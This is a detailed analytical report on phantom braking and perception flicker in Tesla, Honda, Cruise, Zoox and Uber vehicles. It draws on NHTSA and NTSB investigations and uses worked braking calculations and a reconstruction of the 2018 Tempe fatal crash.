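NHTSA noted that many complaints came from fast roads in sunny weather, with shadows on the road. A dark shadow with a sharp edge might briefly cause a false detection in a camera network, which has no radar data to check it against. The detection would then disappear as the car gets closer and the view changes, which would fit a slowdown of a second or two.

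People mostly use cruise control on fast roads, much of that driving is by day, and sunny roads usually have shadows on them, so a shadow could often be present when a car brakes without having caused it. To link shadows with braking, one would need to know how often the same cars passed through shadows without slowing. Drivers also look for a reason for the braking, and with no vehicle ahead, a shadow may be the only one they can find. Some shadows come from bridges, so a driver could easily blame the shadow for braking caused by the bridge.

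Oncoming trucks are a more specific possible cause. The owner of the Model 3 that sounded alerts said the problem happened most on two-lane highways, when a large van or semi-truck came the other way in its own lane. NHTSA seems to have had similar cases in mind, because in its 2022 letter the agency asked how Tesla had tested the system against oncoming traffic, large trucks, shadow patterns, glare on the horizon and metal bridges.

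Oncoming trucks could be difficult because they pass close to the lane line. A US highway lane is about 3.7 m wide and a truck about 2.6 m, so a centred truck runs roughly half a metre from the line. If the detected box around it shifts sideways by a little more than that, its corner is in the Tesla's lane. With both vehicles travelling at 25 m/s and 100 m apart, the time to collision is two seconds. A small position error lasting a few frames could therefore look like an imminent head-on crash, but a steady error in the truck's estimated width or the line's estimated position would have the same effect.

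At least one complaint suggests a cause other than flicker. The owner in VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11604996* reported trouble at two specific intersections. A fault that recurs at the same place suggests a constant cause, such as a map error or a fixed object that the network always misreads. Tesla checked the car remotely, found nothing wrong, and treated the unneeded braking as a known limitation rather than a fault to repair, replying that cruise control "may occasionally cause vehicle to brake when not required".

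### The 148 clips and the sealed answer

The most informative public evidence of Tesla's own findings comes from a question NHTSA asked the company in July 2024. The agency requested the peak and average deceleration, the duration, and the speed before and after for each of the "148 clips determined to be false positive slowdowns events in Investigation ...". Investigation #3 was evidently one of Tesla's internal studies, since NHTSA tied the question to its earlier request for them.

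By then, reviewers had watched recorded events and decided in 148 cases that the car had slowed for no reason, so drivers missing real hazards can't explain every complaint. The count doesn't show how common such events were, because the letter doesn't give the number of clips in the study. The label "false positive" also doesn't identify the cause, which could be in the detector, the tracker or the planner.

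Tesla answered in October 2024 and asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its response secret "in perpetuity". Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) argues that the material would reveal how its software works, which data its cars record and how it investigates incidents. Competitors could use this to improve their products, and "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. Some of this is fair, since a full log of what a car detected would help a rival. It is harder to see what a competitor would gain from knowing that a clip lasted 1.8 seconds and peaked at 3 m/s². The closing document contains no measurements from the clips, and its figures for the typical event come from complaints.

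Lawsuits are another way to obtain such records, because a court can order a company to disclose them or appoint an expert to examine a car. Owners have sued Tesla over phantom braking in the US, Australia and Germany. In 2022, NHTSA asked Tesla to list every such lawsuit and arbitration, give Tesla's assessment of each, and hand over any expert reports that the parties had exchanged. The 30 May version of the second letter (NHTSA, 2024) repeated the request for expert reports, but the July letter left it out. The closing document mentions neither lawsuits nor expert findings.

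### Why the complaints fell

NHTSA reported 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 up to closure. Assuming that these are complaints to the agency, and that its totals at different dates are comparable, the whole history can be pieced together:

| Period | New complaints | Per month, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May to December 2021 | 99 | 13 |
| 1 January to 16 February 2022 | 215 | 140 |
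| 17 February to 4 May 2022 | 444 | 175 |
| 5 May 2022 to December 2023 | 357 | 18 |
| 2024 | 45 | 4 |
| 2025 | 19 | 1.6 |
| January to June 2026 | 3 | 0.5 |

Much of the peak in complaints came from publicity rather than a sudden rise in phantom braking. NHTSA noted that complaints coincided with recall 21V-846, the opening of the inquiry and press coverage. The complaint numbers in the opening document support this. They seem to follow the order of filing, and they span a range of about 31,400 over nine months, covering complaints about every make of car. Six in ten of the Tesla complaints fall within the last 1,300 numbers, or about a week and a half of filings. Judging by the number of a complaint filed on 17 February, that burst came around the start of the month. Electrek (2022) also dates a widely read Washington Post story on phantom braking to February.

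Tesla also released two firmware updates, 2022.4.5.1 in February 2022 and 2022.4.5.17 in March, both aimed, in NHTSA's words, at "aspects of the subject system programming that affect unexpected deceleration". This is the closest thing in the file to an admission that software was involved, though the phrase could refer to the perception network, the braking thresholds or both. Complaints peaked in the weeks after the first release. This doesn't show that the update failed, because people were still reporting older events and the inquiry was in the news.

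In the version of its second letter dated 30 May 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla to chart each software release from May 2021 to December 2023 against the cumulative number of affected cars, and to state what each release was for and how well Tesla expected it to work. This would have allowed a direct test of the updates. NHTSA dropped the chart from the July letter but still asked which software each car was running at the time of the incident, so it could have made its own comparison.

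Some of the decline must be due to the ageing of the fleet. Owners tend to complain about a fault when it is new to them. Later they learn to keep a foot near the accelerator, stop using cruise control in traffic, or assume that the agency has heard enough. But the older cars stayed on the road, and the fleet grew. A fairer baseline than the peak is 2021, before most of the publicity, when NHTSA received about 13 complaints a month. In 2025 it received fewer than two a month. Owners getting used to the fault is unlikely, on its own, to explain a drop that large in cars only three to five years old.

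The most likely explanation is that false slowdowns did become rarer or milder, through the 2022 updates or later ones, and that fading attention made the improvement look larger than it was. Complaint counts can't show how much each contributed. In its July 2024 letter, NHTSA also asked about cars from model years 2023 and 2024 for comparison, but it published no figures for them. Tesla could settle the question by releasing the number of false slowdowns per thousand miles of cruise control under each software version, but it has not done so.

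## Sudden braking in Honda cars and in Cruise and Zoox robotaxis

The Tesla inquiry concerned cruise control, which a driver has to switch on. Honda owners have complained about automatic emergency braking (AEB), which runs without the driver switching it on. Since 2022, NHTSA has been investigating complaints of false braking by Honda's version, the Collision Mitigation Braking System. The agency has also investigated two robotaxi companies, Cruise and Zoox, for braking that led to rear-end crashes. Both companies filed recalls and published at least a partial explanation, which Honda has not done.

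### Two inquiries into Honda's emergency braking

NHTSA upgraded its first Honda inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA24002, on 15 April 2024, according to agency papers republished by autoevolution. An engineering analysis is the second stage of a defect investigation, a stage the Tesla inquiry never reached. TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem* explains that investigators now examine the vehicles themselves instead of only studying complaints and crash data.

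By then NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints about CR-Vs from model years 2017 to 2022 and Accords from 2018 to 2022. Owners alleged a crash in 31 of them and an injury in 50. The agency added reports from Honda and from the early-warning data that manufacturers must submit, counted each car once, and arrived at 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that "may relate to the alleged defect". These are allegations, and NHTSA has not confirmed that false braking caused the crashes or injuries. At least 46 of the injury incidents involved no reported crash. Hard braking can injure occupants without a crash by throwing them against their seat belts.

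The other inquiry covers the Insight, a hybrid saloon, and the Passport, an SUV. It began in March 2024 as a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 250,712 cars, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024). On 17 January 2025 the agency upgraded it to EA25002 and added the 2023 Passport, bringing the total to 295,125 cars. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) lists 106 complaints to the agency and 412 reports to Honda, or 475 after removing duplicates, about one for every 620 cars. Three of them allege a crash. The document's table lists three that allege an injury, but its text lists two.

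Honda gave NHTSA much the same answer in both inquiries, that some customers "possibly had an inadequate understanding" of the system and its limitations. According to NHTSA's document, owners complained that dealers had failed to reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal. TFLcar misreads this as Honda telling investigators that its technicians couldn't replicate the problem.

Honda's answer may be right about some cases. If the car ahead is turning off, a driver can see that the lane will be clear in a second, but AEB may brake because the car is still in it. The braking seems needless to the driver, although the system responded to a real vehicle. But a dealer who calls the braking normal is acknowledging that it happens, and the Insight and Passport owners alleged braking with no apparent obstruction in their path. Knowing the system's limits better would not have kept their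 cars from slowing.

### Why a dealer rarely sees the fault

A technician usually looks for a fault by driving the car. Suppose a car brakes falsely once every 1,000 miles, which would be often enough to alarm its owner. The chance of at least one event in a test drive of $m$ miles is

$$P = 1 - e^{-m/1000}$$

The chance of feeling the fault on a ten-mile drive is about 1%. A technician would have to drive roughly 3,000 miles to have a 95% chance of feeling it at least once. If the technician initially thought there was a 50% chance that the car was faulty, one ten-mile drive without the fault should lower that estimate to about 49.7%.

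The formula treats every mile as equally risky, but false braking probably needs particular conditions, such as a certain bend, a low sun, or a truck in the next lane at a certain distance. A dealer's usual test route may never include those conditions, however many miles a technician drives on it. Returning to the spot may not help either, because the other traffic has changed. When NHTSA opened the Insight and Passport inquiry, Motor1 pointed out that the speeds and locations of the events were unknown, as was whether cruise control was active. A technician with only the complaint would not know which conditions to recreate.

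The car's fault memory may not help explain sudden braking. It is good at recording a broken wire or a sensor that has stopped responding. But if a working radar and a working camera together produce a false detection, each component has passed its own checks, and the car may not store a fault code. The car's log of the seconds before the braking would be more useful, and engineers could replay it repeatedly. Tesla's engineers found their October 2021 fault within a day because they could trigger it at will.

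A test drive is likely to be uneventful whether or not the car has a fault, so a dealer's failure to reproduce the braking is very weak evidence that the car is sound. It doesn't support the owner's account either.

### Honda's bulletin and its second version

On 24 July 2026, Honda offered a software update for 2018–2020 Accords and most 2017–2019 CR-Vs. Honda's *Product Update* (2026), service bulletin 26-091, told dealers that the company had found "software programming issues" in the driver-assistance system that may affect emergency braking, and that "unexpected vehicle deceleration may occur" as a result. Honda's manager of recalls, Blank (2026), in *Product Update*, used the same wording in a message to dealers that day and promised that Honda would begin notifying customers in late August.

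On 31 July, after a week, Honda replaced the first version of its *Product Update* (2026) with one that no longer names a fault. The new version describes the update as a way to "enhance driver experience" by changing when the system slows the car, or by how much. It covers adaptive cruise control and road departure mitigation as well as emergency braking. Both versions list the same program numbers for dealers to install, so Honda seems to have changed the description but not the software.

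Honda gave no reason for rewriting the bulletin. One reason may have been legal, since a US manufacturer that decides its cars have a safety defect must file a recall, and "software programming issues" that cause unexpected braking come close to describing such a defect. Honda had also just defended these cars in a class action by more than 100,000 drivers. Its lawyer argued on 27 March 2026 that the system was not "perfect" but not defective either (Law360, *Kathleen A. Cadena et al v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc*), and the jury found for Honda. The case had run for eight years (Carscoops, *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda*), and by the time of the trial it covered the same model years as the bulletin, the Miami Herald reports. The verdict settled whether the system was legally defective, but not whether the cars braked for nothing, and Honda acknowledged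 in its first bulletin four months later that they might.

The update leaves out many of the cars that NHTSA is investigating, including CR-Vs from 2020 on, Accords from 2021 on, and all Insights and Passports. A dealer can install it in about 18 minutes, but owners have to bring in cars that may be nine years old for an update whose stated purpose is a better driving experience.

As of early December 2026, both inquiries appear to be open. NHTSA has not published a closing document for either, and Honda has not recalled the cars for false braking. EA24002 has been in its second stage for more than two and a half years.

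### How a camera and a radar can produce a false emergency

Many cars combine a forward camera, which recognises other cars well but has to estimate their distance, with a forward radar, which measures distance and speed but can only roughly classify objects. Software therefore has to match each object in the image with a radar echo, then take the object's class from the camera and its speed from the radar. The two examples below use invented figures to show how this can go wrong.

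In the first, a car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 50 m behind another car at the same speed. The camera overestimates the distance by 10% and puts the car ahead at 55 m. The radar returns one echo from that car, at 50 m with a closing speed of zero, and another from a stationary metal signpost on the outside of a bend, almost straight ahead, with a closing speed of 30 m/s. When the signpost comes within 60 m, its echo is closer to the camera's estimate than the real car's echo is. If the software simply picks the echo closest to that estimate, it assigns the signpost's closing speed to the car ahead.

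The perception output now contains a stopped car 60 m ahead. The time to collision is 2 seconds, and the required deceleration is 7.5 m/s², close to the tyres' limit. The wrong match lasts a third of a second, until the signpost is 50 m away and the two echoes are level. A radar that scans 20 times a second completes six or seven scans in that time. If the camera's estimate wobbles between 50 and 55 m during those scans, the match can switch back and forth, making the perceived speed of the car ahead flicker between 108 km/h and zero.

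Software can guard against this by comparing speeds as well as positions. A car that stays the same size in the image isn't closing at 30 m/s, and no car can stop dead between two scans. These checks are weaker when a track has little history, for instance just after a car has cut in.

The second example needs no wrong match. The software must also decide whether an object is in the vehicle's own lane, and to do so it has to predict where the lane goes. On a curve of radius $R$, the lane at a distance $x$ ahead has moved sideways from the straight-ahead line by approximately

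$$y = \frac{x^2}{2R}$$

With a radius of 500 m and a distance of 60 m, the sideways offset is 3.6 m, about the width of a US highway lane. A car just entering the curve, whose software still assumes a straight road, will therefore place a vehicle from the neighbouring lane in its own. If that vehicle is stopped, waiting to turn, and the car is doing 25 m/s (90 km/h), the time to collision is 2.4 seconds and the required deceleration is 5.2 m/s². The software has the stopped vehicle's class, position and speed right but its lane wrong, and it corrects the lane once the car has turned far enough into the curve for the software to detect it.

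Either mechanism would fit owners' accounts of sudden braking that no one can repeat, but neither is documented for Honda. The listing for *Honda Engineering Analysis EA24002* on the CarComplaints website names the camera, the radar and the software as components under inquiry, but it doesn't establish which is at fault. "Software programming issues" could mean faulty matching, a bad lane prediction or a braking threshold set too low. The revised bulletin describes changes to when the car slows and by how much. This points slightly towards the threshold, though a repair to the matching software would also change when the car slows.

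### Cruise: 7,632 hard stops and ten crashes

NHTSA opened an inquiry into Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, on 12 December 2022. At the time, NHTSA's *Autonomous Driving System* (2022) listed three crashes and two injuries among an estimated 242 cars. The inquiry covered cars that braked too hard and cars that stopped and did not move again.

NHTSA closed the inquiry on 20 August 2024. By then it had reviewed 7,632 hard-braking events, according to its *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024). NHTSA counted events that passed certain thresholds, such as a rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking", so the total could include justified stops, such as for a child running into the road, as well as phantom braking. NHTSA concluded that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

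Cruise recalled the software on all 1,194 of its cars. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) describes unexpected braking in rare cases when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approaches from behind, and gives three ways it could happen:

- The system inaccurately predicted the immediate path of the road user close behind. This is a prediction error.
- The road user was so close that the sensors became less precise. This is a perception error.
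- The system wrongly responded to a perceived risk ahead that had nothing to do with the road user behind. This could be a false detection, or a planner that overreacted to something real.

Of the three, the loss of sensor precision is the most similar to flicker. At close range, small position errors can greatly change the estimated time to collision. If a cyclist is 2 m behind and closing at 1 m/s, the time to collision is 2 seconds. A 20 cm position error between two scans 0.1 seconds apart adds a false 2 m/s to the closing speed, which cuts the estimate to 0.7 seconds. Cruise did not say whether its estimates fluctuated in this way or were consistently wrong, or how many of the crashes each error caused. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) lists the cause of the defect as "not reported".

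To address the braking, Cruise made a series of updates to its perception, prediction and planning software during 2023 and during a pause in its operations from October 2023 to May 2024. Updates to all three suggest that no single fault explained the braking. NHTSA accepted Cruise's data showing fewer hard-braking incidents afterwards, but didn't include the figures in its closing document.

Cruise filed the recall at NHTSA's request but disagreed with the agency's conclusion. It counted eight collisions that might be related, two fewer than NHTSA. It also told the agency that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. That may be true, and it would matter for judging overall safety, but the recall report doesn't give the figures behind the comparison. The result would depend heavily on how Cruise decided which human braking was "unexpected".

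### Zoox: braking with a rider behind

NHTSA began investigating Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two crashes four days apart in April 2024. In each, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Toyota Highlander fitted with Zoox's driving system. Both crashes happened in daylight and caused minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024).

According to the chronology that Zoox filed with its recall, a motorcyclist in Las Vegas on 24 April accelerated, apparently to overtake, just as the Zoox car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it. In San Francisco on 28 April, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly from behind and crossed from the left side of the Zoox car to the right. The software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked.

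Zoox attributed the braking to two conditions, Reuters reported (Shepardson and Sophia, 2025). The car could react overcautiously when its traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near the adjacent crosswalk. It could also wrongly expect a collision when a motorcyclist or cyclist approached fast from behind. The first is best described as a planning fault, since the cyclist is really there, and the second as a prediction fault. Zoox did not report a perception fault or anything that suggests intermittent detections.

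Braking in response to a motorcycle behind the car makes sense only if the system expects the rider to end up in front, for example by passing and cutting in. If that expectation is wrong, braking increases the danger. For example, if a motorcycle is 10 m behind a car travelling at 10 m/s and closing at 5 m/s, and neither changes speed or steers, they collide after 2 seconds at a relative speed of 5 m/s (18 km/h). If the car brakes at 5 m/s², they collide after about 1.2 seconds at a relative speed of 11 m/s (40 km/h), and the rider has 0.8 seconds less to swerve.

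NHTSA closed the inquiry on 31 March 2025, concluding that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, all with vulnerable road users, and that three of them caused injuries (*Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2025). Zoox had given the agency data on its hard-braking events, but NHTSA published no total. The recall covered 258 vehicles with software released before 5 November 2024, and NHTSA (2025) confirmed in a letter that Zoox had updated every driverless vehicle by 7 November. Like Cruise, Zoox had told the agency that it saw no defect, arguing that the situations were unlikely and any harm would be slight.

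A robotaxi company can act much faster than a carmaker whose customers own the cars. Zoox put an interim measure in place the day after each crash and had new software in its test cars by 30 July, three months later. It reported that neither problem had occurred again.

### Crashes under AEB, cruise control and full automation

| Function and vehicles | Reports or events | Crashes | Injury incidents |
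|---|---|---|---|
| AEB, Honda CR-V and Accord | 1,294 complaints to NHTSA | 31 in complaints, 47 from all sources | 50 in complaints, 93 from all sources |
| AEB, Honda Insight and Passport | 475 reports from all sources | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Cruise control, Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 25,900 reports from all sources | 0 | 0 |
| Automated driving, Cruise | 7,632 hard-braking events, justified or not | 10 | 4 |
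| Automated driving, Zoox | No total published | 4 | 3 |

Most of these rows can't be compared directly. NHTSA orders robotaxi companies to report crashes, whereas a Honda crash gets into the record only if somebody connects it with the braking and reports it. Robotaxis also drive in cities, with cyclists and motorcyclists close behind. A fair comparison of Zoox's four collisions among 258 vehicles with Honda's three among 295,125 would need the miles driven, which NHTSA's closing documents don't give.

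Honda and Tesla complaints to NHTSA make the best comparison, because both came from ordinary owners through the same channel and in similar numbers. Owners alleged 31 crashes in 1,294 complaints about Honda's AEB, while the agency knew of no crashes among 1,182 complaints about Tesla's cruise control. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference. The most likely reason is that AEB brakes harder and can do so in town, where the next car may be only a few metres behind. Drivers using cruise control may also have pressed the accelerator sooner, since many had felt the car slow before. Publicity probably contributed too, by prompting many mild complaints about Teslas that owners of other makes would not have filed.

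The robotaxi record doesn't show worse outcomes when nobody is at the wheel to cancel the braking, though one would expect them. A safety driver was in the driver's seat in all three crashes that led to the Cruise inquiry and in both Zoox crashes of April 2024. The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025) notes that Zoox's converted test cars always carry a safety driver, while its purpose-built robotaxis have no manual controls. Zoox reported no occurrence of either fault in the driverless vehicles.

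A safety driver probably can't do much about this kind of braking. In the motorcycle example, the impact comes 1.2 seconds after the car starts to brake. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would press the accelerator too late, even if they were watching the mirror. Overriding the system is more useful in slowdowns like those in the Tesla complaints, which lasted up to three seconds and usually happened with more space behind the car.

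Having someone at the wheel should matter most when a car stops and stays stopped. In its Cruise inquiry, NHTSA found that the risk from immobilised cars depended heavily on where they were and whether their hazard lights made them easy to see. None of the immobilised cars it reviewed had been involved in a crash or an injury. Neither Cruise's recall report nor NHTSA's closing document records whether anyone was at the wheel in the other seven of Cruise's ten crashes.

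## Changing object classes and the fatal Uber test crash of 2018

Unstable perception can also contribute to a car failing to brake when it should, as it did in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber test vehicle, a Volvo XC90 SUV fitted with the company's experimental automated driving system, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide, lit road away from any crosswalk. The safety operator at the wheel was looking down at her phone.

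The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the recorded data from Uber. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows moment by moment how the software classified Herzberg and where it predicted she would go. Neither Tesla nor Honda has released anything comparable, so this is the only case in this report where outsiders can trace flicker from the perception output to the brakes.

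### The log from 5.6 seconds before impact

The SUV was traveling in the right-hand through lane at about 45 mph (20 m/s). Herzberg came from the median on its left and crossed the start of two left-turn lanes, then the left through lane. The NTSB lists only changes in the system's output, so each entry below applies until the next one.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Tracking history | Predicted path |
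|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | First detection | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | None, new object | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Discarded | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Kept since 4.2 | Along the lane next to the SUV's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Discarded at each switch | Switches between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Discarded | Static |
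| 2.5 | Bicycle | Kept since 2.6 | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Discarded | Static, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Discarded | Along the SUV's own lane |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Kept since 1.2 | Along the SUV's own lane |

The software labeled unknown objects "other". The sensors worked throughout, and the system reported no faults. It detected Herzberg in time and located her well enough, but it repeatedly changed her label and never classified her as a pedestrian.

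The NTSB gives two explanations for the missing label that don't fit together well. In one passage it writes that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk, and in another that the software could identify pedestrians but would not predict that they would cross the road there. Press reports took up the first explanation. For example, Beene and Levin (2019) wrote in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise jaywalkers. The second explanation is more plausible, because the software had a rule for predicting the movements of pedestrians away from crosswalks, which would have been pointless if it could never label them as pedestrians.

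### How the label decided the path

The software predicted an object's path from its goal, meaning where an object of that class would normally be heading, and from its tracking history. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper from the same investigation, describes how the goal depended on the label:

- A vehicle or bicycle in a travel lane normally had the goal of moving along that lane with the traffic.
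- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's observed velocity, but only while it continued to classify them as a pedestrian.
- An "other" object had no goal, and the software treated its current position as fixed. Unless that position was directly in the SUV's path, the object did not count as a possible obstacle.

When the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. It therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road first as a stationary unknown object, then as a car driving along the next lane, and then as a stationary unknown object again. The SUV had no reason to brake for a stationary object beside its lane or a car staying in the next lane.

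Extending a straight line through Herzberg's past positions, without classifying her, would have given a correct warning almost four seconds before impact. She was about 10 feet from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact and had just entered the left through lane at 3.9 seconds. By NTSB's road measurements, she had covered roughly 3 m in those 1.7 seconds, a speed of about 1.75 m/s. The lane is 4.1 m wide, so at that speed she would enter the SUV's lane 2.4 seconds later and leave it 4.7 seconds later. The SUV needed about 3.7 seconds to reach her line, so she would still be in its lane when it arrived. The log places her partly in the SUV's path 1.5 seconds before impact, which is 2.4 seconds after she entered the left lane.

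Loss of history was not the only fault, because a stable label would have helped only if it was correct. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed "bicycle", so the software had a growing history of the object's movement. Herzberg moved about 1.75 m sideways in that second, but the predicted path still ran straight along the next lane. The assumption that bicycles follow lanes evidently outweighed her observed movement. Earlier, the label stayed "other" from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, and the software kept treating her as stationary although she was walking.

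The wrong assumption also affected the steering. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software detected an unknown object partly in the SUV's lane and planned to pass it on the right. This would have made sense for a stationary object, but Herzberg was walking from left to right, into the SUV's planned path, and within 0.3 seconds the plan no longer worked. The software then classified her as a bicycle again and, because she was now in the SUV's lane, assumed she would travel along it. Only then did it predict a collision, based on her current position, because it still did not predict that she was crossing.

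Uber has not explained why its software discarded an object's tracking history when the object's class changed. One common reason is that a tracker matches detections only to tracks of the same class, which keeps a passing cyclist's track from absorbing a parked car. A bicycle detection then cannot extend a vehicle's track, so it starts a new one. Uber's software may have worked this way, since the NTSB writes that the software treated Herzberg as a new object after each change of class.

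Class changes within a single track are normal. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) tested lidars mounted along a street, and its classifier went through several classes while its estimate of an object's size was still growing. Each object kept one track, and the most frequent label on that track was correct for 47 of 48 objects. The exception was a cyclist riding straight at the lidar, who looked as narrow as a pedestrian. The study suggests giving the classifier more memory, a remedy that also applies to other cases. The most frequent label over a whole track is easier to get right than a label the car must act on immediately, but the study shows that a system can change an object's label without losing the record of where the object has been.

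### The last moment for a full stop

When Uber's software braked, it limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, to 5 m/s³. The jerk limit makes braking smooth, but at 20 m/s it adds a lot to the stopping distance.

Reaching 7 m/s² at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds. During that time the car loses

$$\Delta v = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 \times 1.4^2 = 4.9\ \text{m/s}$$

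and travels

$$d_1 = 20 \times 1.4 - \tfrac{1}{6} \times 5 \times 1.4^3 \approx 25.7\ \text{m}$$

From the remaining 15.1 m/s, full braking at 7 m/s² takes another

$$d_2 = \frac{15.1^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 16.3\ \text{m}$$

The total stopping distance is 42 m. When the SUV came out of a curve onto the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 243 feet (74 m) from the point of collision. That left 32 m to spare, which it would cover in 1.6 seconds. The software could have started braking as late as about 2.3 seconds before impact and still stopped just short of Herzberg without exceeding its limits.

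| Braking limits | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Latest start for a full stop |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s², jerk 5 m/s³ (Uber, at the time) | 42 m | 2.3 s before impact |
| 7 m/s², jerk 20 m/s³ (Uber, after the crash) | 32 m | 1.8 s before impact |
| 9.0 m/s² at once (the most the road surface allowed) | 22 m | 1.3 s before impact |

All the switching between "vehicle" and "other" happened in the 1.6 seconds from 3.9 to 2.3 seconds before impact. By the end of that period, the label had just settled on "bicycle", and the predicted path was in the wrong lane. Flicker therefore took up most of the time in which an ordinary stop was possible, and the false assumption about bicycles took up the rest.

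The SUV did not need to stop completely, because Herzberg was moving out of its way. The label began to switch 3.8 seconds before impact. If the software had braked gently from then on, at 2 m/s², the SUV would have reached the crash point 0.9 seconds later than it did, at about 24 mph instead of 39. By then Herzberg would have been about 1.6 m further on, perhaps just clear of the car.

*Fast or Accurate?* (2022) argues for much the same policy, since with no other cars on the road, slowing down to resolve the uncertainty would probably have been safe and would quite likely have saved her life. This is convincing for Tempe but harder to defend as a general rule, because a slowdown of 2 m/s² for no visible reason is what many Tesla owners complained to NHTSA about. If labels switch as often as the lidar test suggests, a car that slowed at every switch would be slowing constantly. A narrower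 rule would be to slow when the label is unsettled and at least one plausible label puts the object in the car's path, as "pedestrian" would have at Tempe.

### One second without braking

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of braking or 5 m/s³ of jerk. The software then began "action suppression", a one-second hold on braking, while it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path. The operator was supposed to notice the danger and take over during the hold. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* says that the system alerted the driver when the hold began, but NTSB's log shows no alert until the hold ended a second later.

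Once the second had passed, the car braked up to the limits if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe, which is odd because these were the cases where a crash was certain.

Uber's reason was phantom braking. It told NTSB that it was concerned about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. NTSB's *Preliminary Report* gives a similar purpose, reducing "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". That report also gives 6.5 m/s² for the threshold and 1.3 seconds for the moment of recognition, but the final report replaced both figures. Uber's record gave it reason to worry about sudden stops. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test vehicles were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind.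 NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

A one-second hold can filter out false alarms that last less than a second, as flickering detections often do. But it also delays the response to a real hazard by a second after the software has decided that the situation is urgent. At 19 m/s, the SUV covered about 19 m during the hold. The design also gave the operator less time than people usually need to react. The braking calculations for the Tesla cases assumed a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, but the Uber operator had to notice the hazard without a warning and act within one second.

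The hold ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the alert sounded. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed by a few miles an hour only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

By the time action suppression began, the jerk limit, which capped how quickly braking could increase, mattered more than the suppression. Removing the suppression alone would have reduced the impact speed only a little. The SUV was about 21 m from Herzberg, and stopping in that distance would have required decelerating at nearly 9 m/s², about the most the road surface allowed. If the software had braked immediately, at up to 7 m/s² and with jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the SUV would still have hit her at between 32 and 36 mph. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have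 been about 25 mph, which pedestrians are much more likely to survive.

Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking (AEB) during automated driving because the Volvo's radar could have interfered with Uber's, which used the same frequencies, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement across the road. The AEB would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, mostly because the slower car gave her time to cross. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

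Volvo tested its own product and assumed ideal sensors. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed at which Volvo designed the system to respond to pedestrians. NTSB nevertheless found support for the result in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, which used the same model at the speed of the crash. The car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. The production car's system would probably have done better than the experimental one that replaced it.

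### What Uber changed, and what its simulation shows

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018 with different software. The main changes were these:

- The software uses an object's previous positions to predict its path even after the class changes.
- It can give a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer holds back braking in an emergency. Uber shortened the hold in steps while testing the effect, then removed it.
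- It brakes hard to reduce the severity of a crash it cannot prevent.
- The jerk limit is 20 m/s³, four times the old one.
- Volvo's AEB stays on. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system takes priority when both command braking.

Uber reported that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters. From 25 mph the car can stop within the new limits in about 11 m, so the software can track an uncertain object for longer before it has to decide whether to brake. The result is therefore weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph, the speed at which Uber had used action suppression.

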